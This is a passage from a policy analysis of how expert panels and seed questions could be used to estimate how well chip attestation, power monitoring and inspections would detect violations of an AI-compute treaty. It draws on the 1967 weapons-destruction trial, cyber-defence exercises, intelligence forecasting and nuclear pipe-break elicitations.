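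None of these results comes from treaty verification, and the hip-fracture panel was very small. But they all suggest inviting a wide range of people, including some early in their careers, and then testing them.

### Developers, employers and secrets

The engineer who built a power meter knows the most about it but also has the most reason to believe in it. The closest evidence on this bias comes from cancer researchers' forecasts of whether laboratory studies would give the same results when repeated. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* found that they were more optimistic about studies in their own area, where 63% of their forecasts gave a probability of 75% or higher, compared with 51% elsewhere. They were also slightly less accurate in their own area, although that difference could be due to chance. The researchers were not necessarily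 judging their own work, as a developer would be, so a developer's bias could well be larger.

Leaving developers out altogether would waste what they know. Hanea and Nane recommend that one or two specialists help to write the seed questions, and those specialists then can't be panellists. This role would suit a developer with unpublished test results, who could also brief the panel and answer its questions without giving any estimates. But the field is small, and if everyone who has tested a power meter writes seed questions, nobody on the panel will have tested one. A partial solution is to let developers estimate detection for tools that compete with theirs or, better, for layers in which they have no stake.

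An engineer who speaks for a company may feel bound to repeat its position. Nvidia's staff reportedly contradicted their own trade association on chip tracking, but only in private. A panel should therefore invite engineers as individuals and keep their answers anonymous. Former inspectors may hope for jobs in a new inspectorate, which might incline them to rate inspection highly.

Government agencies with different interests can also draw opposite lessons from the same exercise. In 1967 the US government rehearsed destroying nuclear weapons under inspection, in the last and largest of the arms control trials documented in the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP*. The Atomic Energy Commission, which had weapon designs to protect, doubted that the rehearsal was worthwhile. Its staff had expected few surprises, if any, and saw no reason afterwards to change their minds, according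 to a memo to its commissioners, *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1967). The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency ran the exercise, and its own report, *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), concluded that nobody can anticipate every problem and recommended another full test before foreign inspectors carried out a real inspection.

Each agency's judgment suited its interests, but that doesn't tell us which was right. If the Commission's staff had written down in advance how many fake weapons they expected the inspectors to identify, anyone could have checked that number against the result.

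Secrecy is harder to manage than bias. Satellites and intercepted signals belong to national governments, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect some monitoring of AI computing to stay under national control too. That strengthens the case for separate national panels, but the two panels could still answer the same seed questions and seal their answers before a joint field trial. Each government would then learn how well calibrated the other's experts were without either revealing a secret.

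### What makes a good seed question?

The experts must not already know the answer to a seed question. Hanea and Nane rate highest the seeds that are about the experts' own subject and whose answers will appear soon after the session. They also accept seeds whose answers already exist or seeds from a neighbouring subject, but treat seeds with both drawbacks as a last resort.

Seed questions can closely resemble target questions even when nobody can ever observe the targets' answers, as in a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes that Colson and Cooke describe. For the seeds, nine experts estimated fish catches, spending on sport fishing and similar quantities for 2006, before the official figures came out. The target questions included what these quantities would have been in 2006 if ships had never brought invasive species into the lakes. Nobody can observe that outcome, just as nobody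 can observe a hundred states cheating on a treaty. But the seeds at least tested the experts on the same quantities in the same lakes, and the experts' calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion.

A seed question also has to require the same kind of thinking as a target question, which requires weighing what an inspector can do against what a cheat can do. Using a database of 33 arms control treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues calculate that bilateral treaties rely on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. Asking for that percentage would be a bad seed, even though the answer is known, few experts would know it offhand, and the subject is inspection, because an expert could estimate it only by trying to remember treaties.

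General-knowledge questions are worse because experts do no better on them than non-experts, as Colson and Cooke note, and scores on them don't seem to predict performance in an expert's own field. But *I Know I Know It, I Know I Saw It* (Bornstein and Zickafoose, 1999) found that people who were overconfident about general knowledge also tended to be overconfident about what they had seen as eyewitnesses. The two findings are compatible if overconfidence carries over between subjects and knowledge doesn't. Both tasks in the 1999 study tested memory, so its result is weak evidence about forecasting. General-knowledge questions are fine for practising with percentiles, but an analyst shouldn't use them to set weights.

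Seed questions should also take the same form as the target questions. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. A treaty panel has to do both, because it must estimate how many of the attempts that the power meter misses would be caught by inspectors. Some seed questions should therefore take the form "Of the attempts that the first check missed, how many did the second one catch?" Yes-or-no seed questions are a poor choice, too. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* reports that the evidence for performance weighting comes from continuous quantities, not from probabilities of single events.

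The analyst also has to stop the experts from looking up the answers. In the training slides *Classical model*, Colson warns against "google-able" questions. When the answers already exist and the experts are working remotely, Hanea and Nane want a facilitator on the call while the experts respond.

### Candidate seeds for the three layers

No seed can match the target exactly. Hanea and Nane describe biologists who faced the same problem when a parasite infected an oyster species in which nobody had studied it. The biologists wrote seeds about the same parasite in another oyster species, and about another parasite in the same species. For a treaty panel, some seeds can likewise cover the target's verification tool used against a weak opponent, and others a different tool used against a more serious opponent.

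| Layer | Possible seed question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chip attestation | Of 20 chip models that a security laboratory attacked last year, how many gave up their secret key within 30 working days? | The laboratory's unpublished records |
| Chip attestation | Of 200 chips in a data centre 900 km from a server, how many return a signed reply within 10 milliseconds? | A new trial, with no cheating |
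| Power monitoring | What was the average load last month, in megawatts, of the data centre in these satellite images? | The operator's or utility's meter |
| Power monitoring | A hired team has a month to disguise 40 training runs. How many does the detector flag within an hour? | A new trial |
| On-site inspection | What share of fake nuclear weapons did inspectors identify in the 1967 exercise? | Government records |
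| On-site inspection | Of 50 dummy servers among 500 real ones, how many do two inspectors find in a day? | A new trial |

The laboratory's records would be the most informative seed for attestation, if an analyst could get them. Chipmakers have little reason to let anyone reveal which of their products failed, so getting the records may take a government's help. But the laboratory works to a deadline and a budget, whereas a state could spend two years on one chip and might control one of the chip's suppliers, so an expert could predict the laboratory's results very well and still know nothing about compromised factories.

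The reply-time seed is easy to produce and tests whether experts know how real networks behave. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, so a 10-millisecond round trip reaches at most about 1,000 kilometres away, and usually less because cables rarely run straight. The seed involves no cheating, and a chip that is in the right place but replies too late is a false alarm. It therefore suits a target question about the false-alarm rate better than one about detection.

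To find undeclared sites, verifiers would need to be able to estimate a data centre's load from satellite images. Their estimates could be checked against utility bills, where these exist and the owner agrees to share them. But analysts can ask only about sites they know of. Epoch AI's open-source data centre records covered only 10–20% of the computing power in GPU clusters as of early 2025, and Epoch AI calls its coverage of Chinese companies particularly poor. Seed questions based on known sites would therefore mostly involve buildings that nobody had tried to hide.

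The disguised training runs are a much better match, since they test the right tool against an opponent who is trying to beat it. A month is much shorter than two years, but the analyst can learn something about the effect of extra time by giving one team a day to prepare, another a week and another a month. An expert who correctly predicts how much the detection rate falls between a day and a month has shown some of the skill needed to answer the target question. The trials should use several laboratories and detectors, so that the results behind the seed questions don't all share a cause.

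### What the 1967 exercise can teach a panel

The 1967 exercise is a rare full-scale trial of inspection with known answers. Teams of two or four inspectors, nearly all serving military officers, tried to tell 40 real nuclear weapons from 32 fakes. They were right 49% of the time with the least access and 81% with the most, which included studying X-ray plates. If every team saw the same mix, calling every weapon real would have been right 56% of the time, more often than the inspectors with the least access were.

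The inspectors also analysed uranium and plutonium in laboratories whose technicians sometimes secretly swapped the material or altered the equipment. The technicians interfered with 187 of the 504 sample operations, and the inspectors correctly identified seven of those 187, or about 4%. They detected most of the seven because of faulty equipment or a technician's mistake. A final team of three professional scientists detected no interference.

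The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency called 4% a substantial risk for the evader. The risk grows with repetition, so a cheat who makes twenty substitutions, each with an independent 7 in 187 chance of exposure, has a 53% chance of being exposed at least once. Anyone writing a seed based on these results would have to specify whether it meant one substitution or a whole campaign of them.

Anyone can now read the exercise's results online, which is the obvious problem with using it as a seed. The details filled two further volumes, one classified Confidential and the other Secret. An American analyst with a security clearance might find figures there that are still unpublished, but a Chinese panel couldn't use them.

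The exercise also differs from a treaty inspection in ways that probably helped the inspectors. They knew they were looking for fakes, and nearly half of the weapons were fake, whereas a treaty inspector might see nothing suspicious for years and stop expecting to. The evaders were technicians working under their own government's safety rules, and they were still getting better at evasion when the test ended. But the inspectors had limited training, and a professional inspectorate might do better.

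A new trial with dummy servers would avoid the publicity problem and involve the right equipment. The dummies could be modelled on the fake machines described in the Super Micro indictment. The 1967 exercise took about 43 person-years, but a trial in one data hall could be far smaller. Its designers could also appoint a host team allowed to delay the inspectors, mislead them and restrict where they go. Without such a team, the seed question would test whether experts know how well inspectors spot a dummy, but would leave out most of the ways a government can interfere with a visit.

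### Why discovered smuggling can't supply the answers

Chip smuggling looks like an ideal source of seeds, but nobody knows how many chips the smugglers have hidden. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Part of that estimate starts from public allegations, which add up to about 282,000. Epoch AI then divides by the share of smuggling that it thinks has come to light, and it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible, with a median of 25%. On the alleged total alone, a rate of 80% would imply about 350,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, and a rate of 10% about 2.8 million. (The published range is narrower because it discounts doubtful allegations and includes a separate estimate from the resale market in China.)

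The detection rate is therefore an assumption in this calculation. Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and says the evidence can't settle whether 10% or 80% is closer. If an analyst used 660,000 as the answer to a seed question, experts would score well by making the same guess as Epoch AI about how much smuggling goes undetected, which is what the panel is supposed to estimate.

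Even the 282,000 figure is uncertain. Two cases account for almost 90% of it, so one investigation more or fewer could have changed it greatly. Courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations. In the largest case, prosecutors say that $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a front company, but in the indictment they explicitly trace only $510 million worth to China.

Individual cases also mislead because court records cover only the violators who were caught. Suppose 100 smuggling rings are operating, and within a year the authorities find all 25 careless ones and none of the 75 careful ones. An analyst who writes seed questions from the court records might ask how many months each ring lasted before the authorities found it. An expert who believes that every ring is found within a year would be right on every seed question but wrong about the 75 careful rings. Performance weighting would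 then favour this expert's estimate of how likely a treaty is to catch a careful state.

In a field trial the analyst plants the violations, and so can also count the ones that nobody finds.

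## How accurate have experts been on security questions that were later checked?

Cyber defence exercises already offer a way to check experts' security estimates. One team attacks a practice network while others defend it, and the organisers can record which attacks work. Researchers can ask participants for estimates beforehand and compare those estimates with the results. Unlike questions about office rents or fish catches, this tests experts' predictions about an opponent who is trying to win.

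### Fifteen people before a cyber exercise

For *Expert Assessment on the Probability of Successful Remote Code Execution Attacks*, Holm, Sommestad and colleagues surveyed participants in the Baltic Cyber Shield exercise before it began. In the exercise, sixteen attackers faced six defending teams on a network built to resemble critical infrastructure. Most participants were security specialists from governments, armed forces, companies and universities in northern Europe. Fifteen participants completed the survey, apparently all from the defending side.

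The experts estimated the chance that an attacker could run their own program on a defender's machine. In every scenario, the attacker could connect to the machine and had a ready-made exploit for a flaw in it. The scenarios varied in whether the attacker also had a user's access to the service under attack, how severe the flaw was, and whether the machine's memory was protected against running injected code.

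| User's access | Flaw | Mean estimate with memory protection (standard deviation) | Mean estimate without it (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | High severity | 86% (8) | 81% (15) |
| Yes | Medium severity | 75% (12) | 66% (14) |
| No | High severity | 55% (25) | 52% (30) |
| No | Medium severity | 43% (22) | 44% (29) |

Access made the largest difference. Estimates averaged 77% with it and 48% without it. A more severe flaw raised them by about 12 percentage points. Memory protection made no significant difference. In three of the four pairs, the mean estimate was slightly higher with the protection on, although a defence shouldn't help the attacker. This may be noise. Holm and colleagues suggest that a skilled attacker can adapt an exploit to get round the protection. That would explain why it made no significant difference, but not why it would make attacks easier.

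The participants disagreed far more about attackers without access, where the standard deviations were roughly twice as large. They also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, and the averages were similar, at 3.4 with access and 3.2 without. The ratings were therefore a poor guide to how much less reliable the second set of estimates was.

Disagreement on this scale puts a lower limit on the experts' errors, even before anyone knows the true rate. If *t* is the true rate, *m* the mean estimate and *s* the standard deviation of the estimates, then

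average squared error = *s*² + (*m* − *t*)².

The second term can't be negative, so the typical error is at least *s*. For the scenario with the widest spread, *s* is about 30 percentage points, and the typical error would be larger than that if the mean was also wrong.

This assumes that everyone estimated the same thing, which may not be true. The survey instructions were to "assume that you are to carry out" the attack. One of the fifteen participants claimed no expertise in computer security, and three claimed very high expertise. If they all pictured their own attempts, the novice could honestly answer 10% and an expert 90%.

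In *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks*, Holm, Sommestad and colleagues then compared the estimates with attacks carried out during the exercise. They concluded that experts generally give "fairly inaccurate advice" at this level of abstraction, where the question states three conditions and leaves the rest to the expert's knowledge of the network.

That result is discouraging because these experts had advantages that a treaty panel would lack. They had already studied the network, and the attacks were about to take place. A treaty panel would be judging secret preparations at a site that none of its members had seen. However, the experts in the survey could give only single numbers, which put them at a disadvantage. Some said afterwards that they would have preferred to give probability distributions, which would have shown whether they knew how wrong they might be.

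Holm and colleagues also found that a prediction model built from the estimates would probably improve if it gave more weight to people with more expertise. This is weak support for weighting, because in a group of fifteen, one or two people who happened to be right can change the result. Also, in their four larger surveys, neither experience nor self-rated expertise predicted calibration.

### How much the attacker's skill matters

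The same research group ran a larger elicitation on the same kind of attack in *Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks* (Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt, 2012). They described 24 scenarios to experts and combined the answers using Cooke's classical model. The panel expected between 15% and 67% of attacks on servers to succeed, depending on the defences, and between 43% and 67% of attacks on users' own computers.

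Five years later, *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts* (Holm and Sommestad, 2017) reported 1,223 attempts to break into machines with ready-made exploits, of which eight (about 0.7%) succeeded. The panel's lowest estimate for servers was more than twenty times that rate.

The twentyfold gap between the panel's estimate and the test result is not a fair measure of the panel's error. Holm and Sommestad picked their exploits from the results of an automated scan, which can report flaws that aren't there, and ran them without adjusting them to the target. They concluded that attacks on servers are too complicated for novices who can't tune their exploits. The panel was probably thinking of more capable attackers. If so, much of the gap comes from the difference in attackers' skill, and neither figure is a good guide to the other kind of attacker.

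A trial of treaty tools could easily make this mistake in the other direction. If the team playing the cheating state used published disguises without adjusting them, the power meter might catch nearly all its attempts. An analyst who used that detection rate as the answer to a seed question would then reward experts for assuming that cheating states are incompetent.

All eight successes also came from one exploit. Without it, the success rate would have been zero, and a defender might have concluded that the network was safe. The 0.7% average is still misleading, because an attacker who knew which exploit worked wouldn't try the others. A detection rate averaged over evasion routes is misleading for the same reason.

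### Estimating whether an alarm goes off

Intrusion detection is more like treaty verification, because it is meant to notice attacks that the attacker wants to hide. A network-based system examines traffic between computers, a host-based system monitors one computer for suspicious activity, and either can alert the staff.

Sommestad, Holm and colleagues (2014), in *Quantifying the Effectiveness of Intrusion Detection Systems in Operation through Domain Experts*, asked 165 specialists to judge 24 set-ups and weighted their answers by how well they did on test questions. The panel was nearly eight times as large as the largest panel in Colson and Cooke's 33 studies. It judged that having either kind of intrusion detection system mattered most, followed by tuning the system to the network it protects. It considered an up-to-date list of known attacks less important than whether the attacker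 used a well-known flaw that could be patched.

An organisation deciding what to do first could use that ranking, though it is still only the experts' opinion.

Holm (2014), in *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks*, tested Snort, a network-based system that compares traffic with a set of rules describing known attacks. Holm deliberately used an old set of rules and launched 356 severe attacks. Snort detected an average of 54% of the 173 attacks that were already known when the rules came out, and 17% of the 183 newer attacks.

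People in the field had often claimed that systems like Snort can't detect new attacks at all. Holm's test showed that they were right to expect Snort to do much worse on new attacks than on known ones, but its detection rate for new attacks was still well above zero. Some new attacks evidently resembled old ones closely enough to trigger an existing rule.

Holm then looked at how Snort had caught the new attacks, how prone the rules involved were to false alarms, and how easily an attacker could evade them. Allowing for these, Holm conservatively estimated the detection rate for new attacks at 8.2%, down from 17%. The decision about what counts as a dependable detection therefore moved the rate by almost nine points, while chance variation among 183 independent attacks would make the 17% uncertain by about five points either way.

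Snort, with one set of rules, therefore had at least three defensible detection rates. It detected about 35% of all 356 attacks, 17% of the new ones, and 8.2% of the new ones on the conservative estimate. The 35% depends on Holm's mix of attacks, and a different mix could have produced anything between 17% and 54%. The lowest figure is the most relevant to a government worried about a capable opponent, because such an opponent would prefer new methods and try to avoid the rules. Gargiulo and Kulp's power detector had the same weakness against an unfamiliar disguise.

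Holm's figures don't directly test the 165 specialists' judgments, because the two studies measured different things. The specialists judged whether a system would make its operators aware of an attack. Some of their set-ups were tuned to the network, and some had current rules. Holm counted detections by one program with outdated rules. Careful tuning could raise the rate above Holm's, and operators who ignore alarms could lower it.

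The studies also define a "known" attack differently. The specialists considered whether the flaw was well known, while Holm considered whether the attack was older than the rules. A well-known attack can still be newer than a system's rules if nobody has updated them. Holm's test therefore can't show whether the specialists were right to rank up-to-date rules below how well known the flaw was.

A treaty panel could avoid this problem by writing its question and designing the trial at the same time. If the panel estimates how many violations inspectors would confirm, a trial that counts only the meter's alarms won't show whether that estimate is right.

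### Intelligence analysts and national security officials

Treaty panels would also need people who understand how governments behave, such as intelligence analysts. Analysts have a longer record than engineers of making forecasts that were later checked. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, assessed 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and rated both their calibration and their discrimination as very good.

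Discrimination, which is separate from calibration, is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Suppose it rains on half of all days. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. A forecaster who says 60% before every wet day and 40% before every dry day discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated, because it always rains after a 60% forecast and never after a 40% forecast.

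The Brier score depends on both qualities. For one forecast it is

(*f* − *o*)²,

where *f* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

How good a score is depends on how hard the questions were. One of the study's authors gave a sample forecast in the magazine Policy Options, in which an analyst put the chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months at 1 in 10. If an analyst made 100 forecasts like this and one war followed, the average score would be 0.018. That looks excellent, but anyone who expected things to stay as they were could have achieved it.

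In the second example, an analyst was "almost certain" (9 in 10) that distrust would keep a country and an armed or political group from forming a stronger alliance. This is also a forecast of little change, but it is harder to score because someone has to decide what counts as a stronger alliance.

The Canadian forecasts included hard ones as well as easy ones. The study's data, released as *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2026), include each forecast's difficulty rating, its time period and the analyst's experience. Mandel and Barnes found that discrimination was better on the easier forecasts and among senior analysts. The hard forecasts are a better guide to how analysts would do on a treaty panel, where few questions about hidden violations would be easy.

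Other national security professionals have done much worse. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), by Jeffrey Friedman, analyses more than 60,000 judgments that roughly 1,900 officials from over forty NATO allies and partners made about the present and future state of the world. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only about 60% of the time, according to *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), a summary from Dartmouth, Friedman's university.

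On those statements the officials' average Brier score would be

0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33.

They would have done better to answer 50% every time.

The Canadian analysts probably did so much better than Friedman's officials because they made forecasts as part of their daily work, presumably on countries they followed closely, and could choose what to forecast. Friedman's officials had to answer every question in the survey. Members of a treaty panel would be specialists like the Canadian analysts, but like Friedman's officials they would have to answer the questions they were given, including some they would never have chosen to put a number on. Such a panel would therefore probably be less accurate than the Canadian analysts and more accurate than Friedman's officials.

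The Canadian analysts may also be unusual among intelligence analysts. Mandel and Irwin (2021) review about a decade of this research in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* and note that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy, so they don't know how good they are. A service that lets researchers score its forecasts may well be more accurate than one that refuses.

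*Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* describes a way to score forecasts made in imprecise words, and reports reasonable calibration in ten publicly available products. Two of these were declassified US National Intelligence Estimates, which are formal assessments by the country's intelligence agencies. Ten products is a small sample, and whoever turns a phrase such as "we judge it likely" into a number has some freedom to make the forecast look better or worse. The paper's argument for scoring forecasts is stronger, as it cites research in other complex fields in which experts who only reviewed their own work often drew the wrong lessons.

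Friedman also found that two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' judgments. Such training may not cure the problem, but a panel that will meet for a day or more has no good reason to leave it out.

The officials were also especially prone to false positives, meaning that they too readily believed false statements. If experts on a treaty panel share this tendency, they may give a higher detection rate when asked how many violations the inspectors would find than when asked how many the inspectors would miss. An analyst could test for this by asking half the panel the first question and the other half the second. If one half says that inspectors would find 70 of 100 violations and the other half says that they would miss 50, the wording may explain some of the 20-point gap.

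### Getting the order right and the numbers wrong

An expert can rank verification layers correctly and still be badly wrong about every detection rate. Suppose a panel estimates that inspections catch 80% of a certain kind of violation and power monitoring catches 60%, when the true rates are 40% and 30%. A government that can afford only one will rightly choose inspections.

The same estimates could lead it to sign a treaty that doesn't deter cheating. Under the payoff formula used earlier for nuclear inspection, a state that gains as much from undetected cheating as it loses from exposure will cheat whenever its chance of being caught is below 50%. If the panel's estimate of 80% were right, inspections alone would deter such a state, but at the true rate of 40% they wouldn't.

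A government deciding whether a treaty is safe to sign therefore needs to know the absolute rate well enough to tell which side of the threshold it falls on. A rough estimate is sometimes enough. If the threshold is 50% and the panel's 90% interval is 70% to 95%, even a moderately overconfident panel is probably right that the rate is above the threshold. An interval of 45% to 80% includes the threshold, so it would leave the question open.

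A ranking is more useful for improving a treaty, but the analyst should rank measures by how much each would raise the detection rate for the same money. Suppose a given sum would raise detection by inspectors from 40% to 45%, or detection by power meters from 30% to 50%. The meters are the better investment, even though inspectors have the higher detection rate before the money is spent.

Small gaps in a ranking are unreliable. In the Baltic Cyber Shield survey, participants disagreed widely, but the 28-point effect of access was still clear. The 12-point effect of the flaw's severity fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). If the participants had been ranking treaty measures, only the first difference would have been a safe basis for spending money. Even then, statistical significance shows only that the experts' answers differed consistently between scenarios, not that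 the answers were right.

Field trials and expert estimates can be combined. A trial might show that a power meter catches 60% of training runs when the evading team has a month to prepare. Experts would then estimate how much lower the rate would be if the team had two years. If they expect two-thirds as many detections, the estimate is 40%. The experts could still misjudge the drop, but they would not have to guess the starting rate.

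## How do panels perform on events that nobody has seen?

The 60% in that example could come from a trial, but the two-thirds has to come from experts. Nobody can check their estimate, because it describes what a government could achieve with two years of preparation. Experts can't be scored on a question without outcomes, so any reason to trust their answer has to come from somewhere else.

Good scores on seed questions are limited evidence of how well an expert can judge events that nobody has seen. If all twenty seeds are about power meters, an expert who understands only meters can score as well as one who also understands governments that cheat. An analyst who thought an expert was equally likely to be either kind before the test should still think so after a perfect score.

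### When does experience make an expert accurate?

In 1994, Fergus Bolger and George Wright proposed two conditions for good expert judgement. The first, *ecological validity*, is that the question falls within the expert's professional experience and asks for a familiar kind of number. The second, *learnability*, is that data, sound models or usable feedback let the expert improve with practice. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) reports that Bolger and Wright had found six studies in which experts judged well and nine in which they judged badly, and thought these conditions explained the difference.

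Weather forecasters meet both conditions, since they state probabilities every day and soon see whether it rained. Life-insurance underwriters meet only the first. An underwriter who accepts a bad risk may not find out for twenty years, and firms judge trainees by how closely they match their seniors. When Wright and colleagues asked underwriters and students how likely people were to die of various causes, both groups guessed too high, and the underwriters' direct estimates were no better. The underwriters did better at judging how many times deadlier one cause was than another. (The researchers inferred that the task was hard to learn partly from this poor result, so the study is only weak support for the theory.)

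Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein studied how skilled firefighters decide. They expected to disagree about expert intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that it deserves trust only where the environment is regular and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right. They also found that expertise is usually uneven. Auditors who are good at checking accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A panel has days to reason and calculate, so its answers aren't pure intuition, but there is no way to calculate the two-thirds figure.

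Power monitoring partly meets these conditions. The physics is regular, and an engineer in a laboratory learns within minutes whether the detector missed a training run. But a government that keeps changing how it disguises its training runs removes much of that regularity, and the engineer doesn't find out when a disguise has worked.

Engineers who test chip attestation get conclusive feedback only when an attack succeeds. If they extract a chip's secret key, they know at once that the chip is vulnerable, but a failed attempt shows only that this attack didn't work. An intelligence service that extracted a key would keep quiet about it.

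Inspectors probably get the worst feedback. They hear about the fakes they catch but seldom about the ones they miss, and their judgments can also affect the evidence they find. Wright and colleagues repeat an example about a waiter who guesses which customers will tip badly, serves them poorly and then receives poor tips. Similarly, an inspector who believes a site is compliant may search it less thoroughly, find nothing and become more confident. Trials with planted dummies would help, because the organisers can tell inspectors what they missed.

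### Twelve experts and the largest pipes

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has faced a similar problem with reactor pipes. If a large pipe breaks, the reactor loses cooling water and its core can overheat. US rules require emergency cooling that could handle a sudden, complete break of the largest pipe. The NRC was considering basing this requirement on a smaller break, and needed to know how often breaks of each size would happen, although only the smallest kind had ever occurred.

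The NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2008) used a panel of twelve specialists from American and European companies, laboratories and regulators. The panel divided the problem by pipe system, material and type of damage. A few panellists calculated break frequencies for well-defined base cases, using operating records or models of how cracks grow. Each panellist then judged how much more or less likely other failures were than a base case, giving a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile and written reasons. The organisers interviewed each panellist separately for a day. After a final group meeting, panellists could revise their answers.

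For pressurised-water reactors, the commoner American type, the combined estimates of breaks per reactor per year were:

| Opening wider than | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ inch | 7 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻³ | 7 × 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻² |
| 7 inches | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 31 inches | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |

For the largest breaks, the 95th percentile of the estimated rate is more than 2,000 times the 5th. At the mean rate, a hundred reactors would have one such break about every 340,000 years, so operating experience will never confirm the estimate.

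The panellists largely agreed on what causes breaks, such as corrosion cracking at welds, but their estimates differed greatly. The 95% confidence bounds on the group's estimates, which reflect this disagreement, were up to a factor of 1,000 apart. The report's summary says that panellists disagreed more about larger breaks, while its conclusions say that break size made no significant difference to how much they disagreed.

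When experts disagree this much, the averaging method matters a lot. If one expert says 10⁻⁶ and another 10⁻¹⁰, their geometric mean is 10⁻⁸, while their arithmetic mean is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, fifty times as high. The NRC used geometric means for its main estimates because they stay close to the panel's median. But someone who thinks the two experts are equally likely to be right should expect the arithmetic mean. The NRC found that the averaging method affected the results more than any other choice it tested, and declined to recommend one set of figures for every use. A treaty panel could have the same problem when violations rarely escape detection. If one expert thinks 1 violation in 1,000 escapes and another thinks 1 in 10, the geometric mean is 1% and the arithmetic mean about 5%.

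### What later evidence could check

The NRC compared the panel's estimates for the smallest breaks with the operating record. For boiling-water reactors, the panel's mean was 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ a year, compared with an observed rate of 5.5 × 10⁻⁴. For pressurised-water reactors, the panel's figure was about twice the observed rate. This is good agreement for such rare events, but many panellists had started from the operating record, so it is weak evidence of how well they judged larger breaks.

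Where the panel deliberately departed from the record, later data offer a better test. Panellists had raised their estimates for pressurised-water reactors because of a newly recognised kind of corrosion cracking. Eide, Rasmuson and Atwood (2008), in *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident Frequencies for the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models*, derived a small-break frequency of 0.00196 per reactor-year from the panel's answers, leaving out leaks from steam-generator tubes. They represented the uncertainty with a gamma distribution, whose mean is one parameter divided by another, here 0.382/195.2. To update it, an analyst adds the number of new breaks to the top and the new reactor-years to the bottom. From 2004 to 2007 there were no such breaks in 252.1 reactor-years, so the updated mean is

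0.382 / (195.2 + 252.1) = 0.00085.

Four years with no breaks more than halved the estimate. This doesn't show that the panel was wrong, because its own distribution gave a 73% chance of that outcome.

Even counting pipe breaks requires judgment. In 1991 a reactor leaked about 80 gallons a minute on average and briefly about 130, and the threshold for a small break was 100. Eide and colleagues calculated a small-break frequency from the 1988–2007 record of 0.00042 without this leak and 0.00127 with it. A treaty would have similar borderline cases, such as a training run that slightly exceeds the limit for an hour.

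For larger breaks, the checks depend more on the original panel. Sallaberry, Brust and colleagues (2025), in *Reexamination of NUREG-1829 Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequency Estimates*, used two methods and estimated frequencies at or below the panel's. One method, a newer computer model of cracking, produced no breaks in the main outlet pipe of a pressurised-water reactor in the equivalent of more than 200,000 simulated 80-year histories. That makes a frequency above about 2 in 10 million a year unlikely for the weld they modelled, but it can't distinguish one in a billion from one in a trillion.

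The other method used operating experience from 2005 to 2024. It gave frequencies at least ten times lower than the panel's for the three largest break sizes. But there were no large breaks to count, so Sallaberry and colleagues counted cracks and leaks, and multiplied their rate by the chance that one leads to a break. They took that chance from the panel's own estimates. In outline, the calculation was

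new break frequency = new crack rate × (panel's break frequency ÷ old crack rate).

If the panel had underestimated the frequency of large breaks by a factor of a hundred, the new figure would be too low by the same factor. The data provided a check on how often pipes crack, which people had observed all along, but not on the step that nobody had observed.

Eide and colleagues treated years without a pipe break as evidence that breaks are rare, which works because a broken pipe is hard to miss. A treaty panel wouldn't have even that evidence, because a year without alarms could mean either that nobody cheated or that cheating went undetected.

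### Why trust an answer that nobody can check?

Breaking a question into parts, as the NRC did, lets experts use what they have seen. But Wright and colleagues describe an experiment in which probabilities calculated from people's estimates of the parts were no better calibrated than direct guesses. In the forecasting experiment involving Theresa May and Rafael Nadal, decomposition helped, but mostly the weaker forecasters. Errors can also build up. For example, a violation might have to get past five checks to escape detection. If an expert puts the chance of getting past each one at 90% when it is really 80%, the calculated chance of escape is 59%, while the true chance is 33%. Decomposition's clearer benefit is that it shows which parts nobody has observed.

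Another possible reason to trust a panel is that a second panel gives the same answer. In 2013, Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall published a panel's estimates of how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea by 2100. The median was 29 centimetres and the 95th percentile was 84. The 2018 ice-sheet study mentioned earlier, in which they also took part, gave 26 and 81 centimetres for two degrees of warming, and 51 and 178 for five degrees. Comparing the two studies doesn't show how far opinion had moved, because the newer panel answered separately for two levels of warming, and the 2013 figures are close to one set of answers and far below the other. A repeat tests stability only if the question stays the same. Even then, scientists who rely on the same models can repeat the same mistake. The underwriters' answers would probably have looked very stable too, since firms trained them to agree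 with their seniors.

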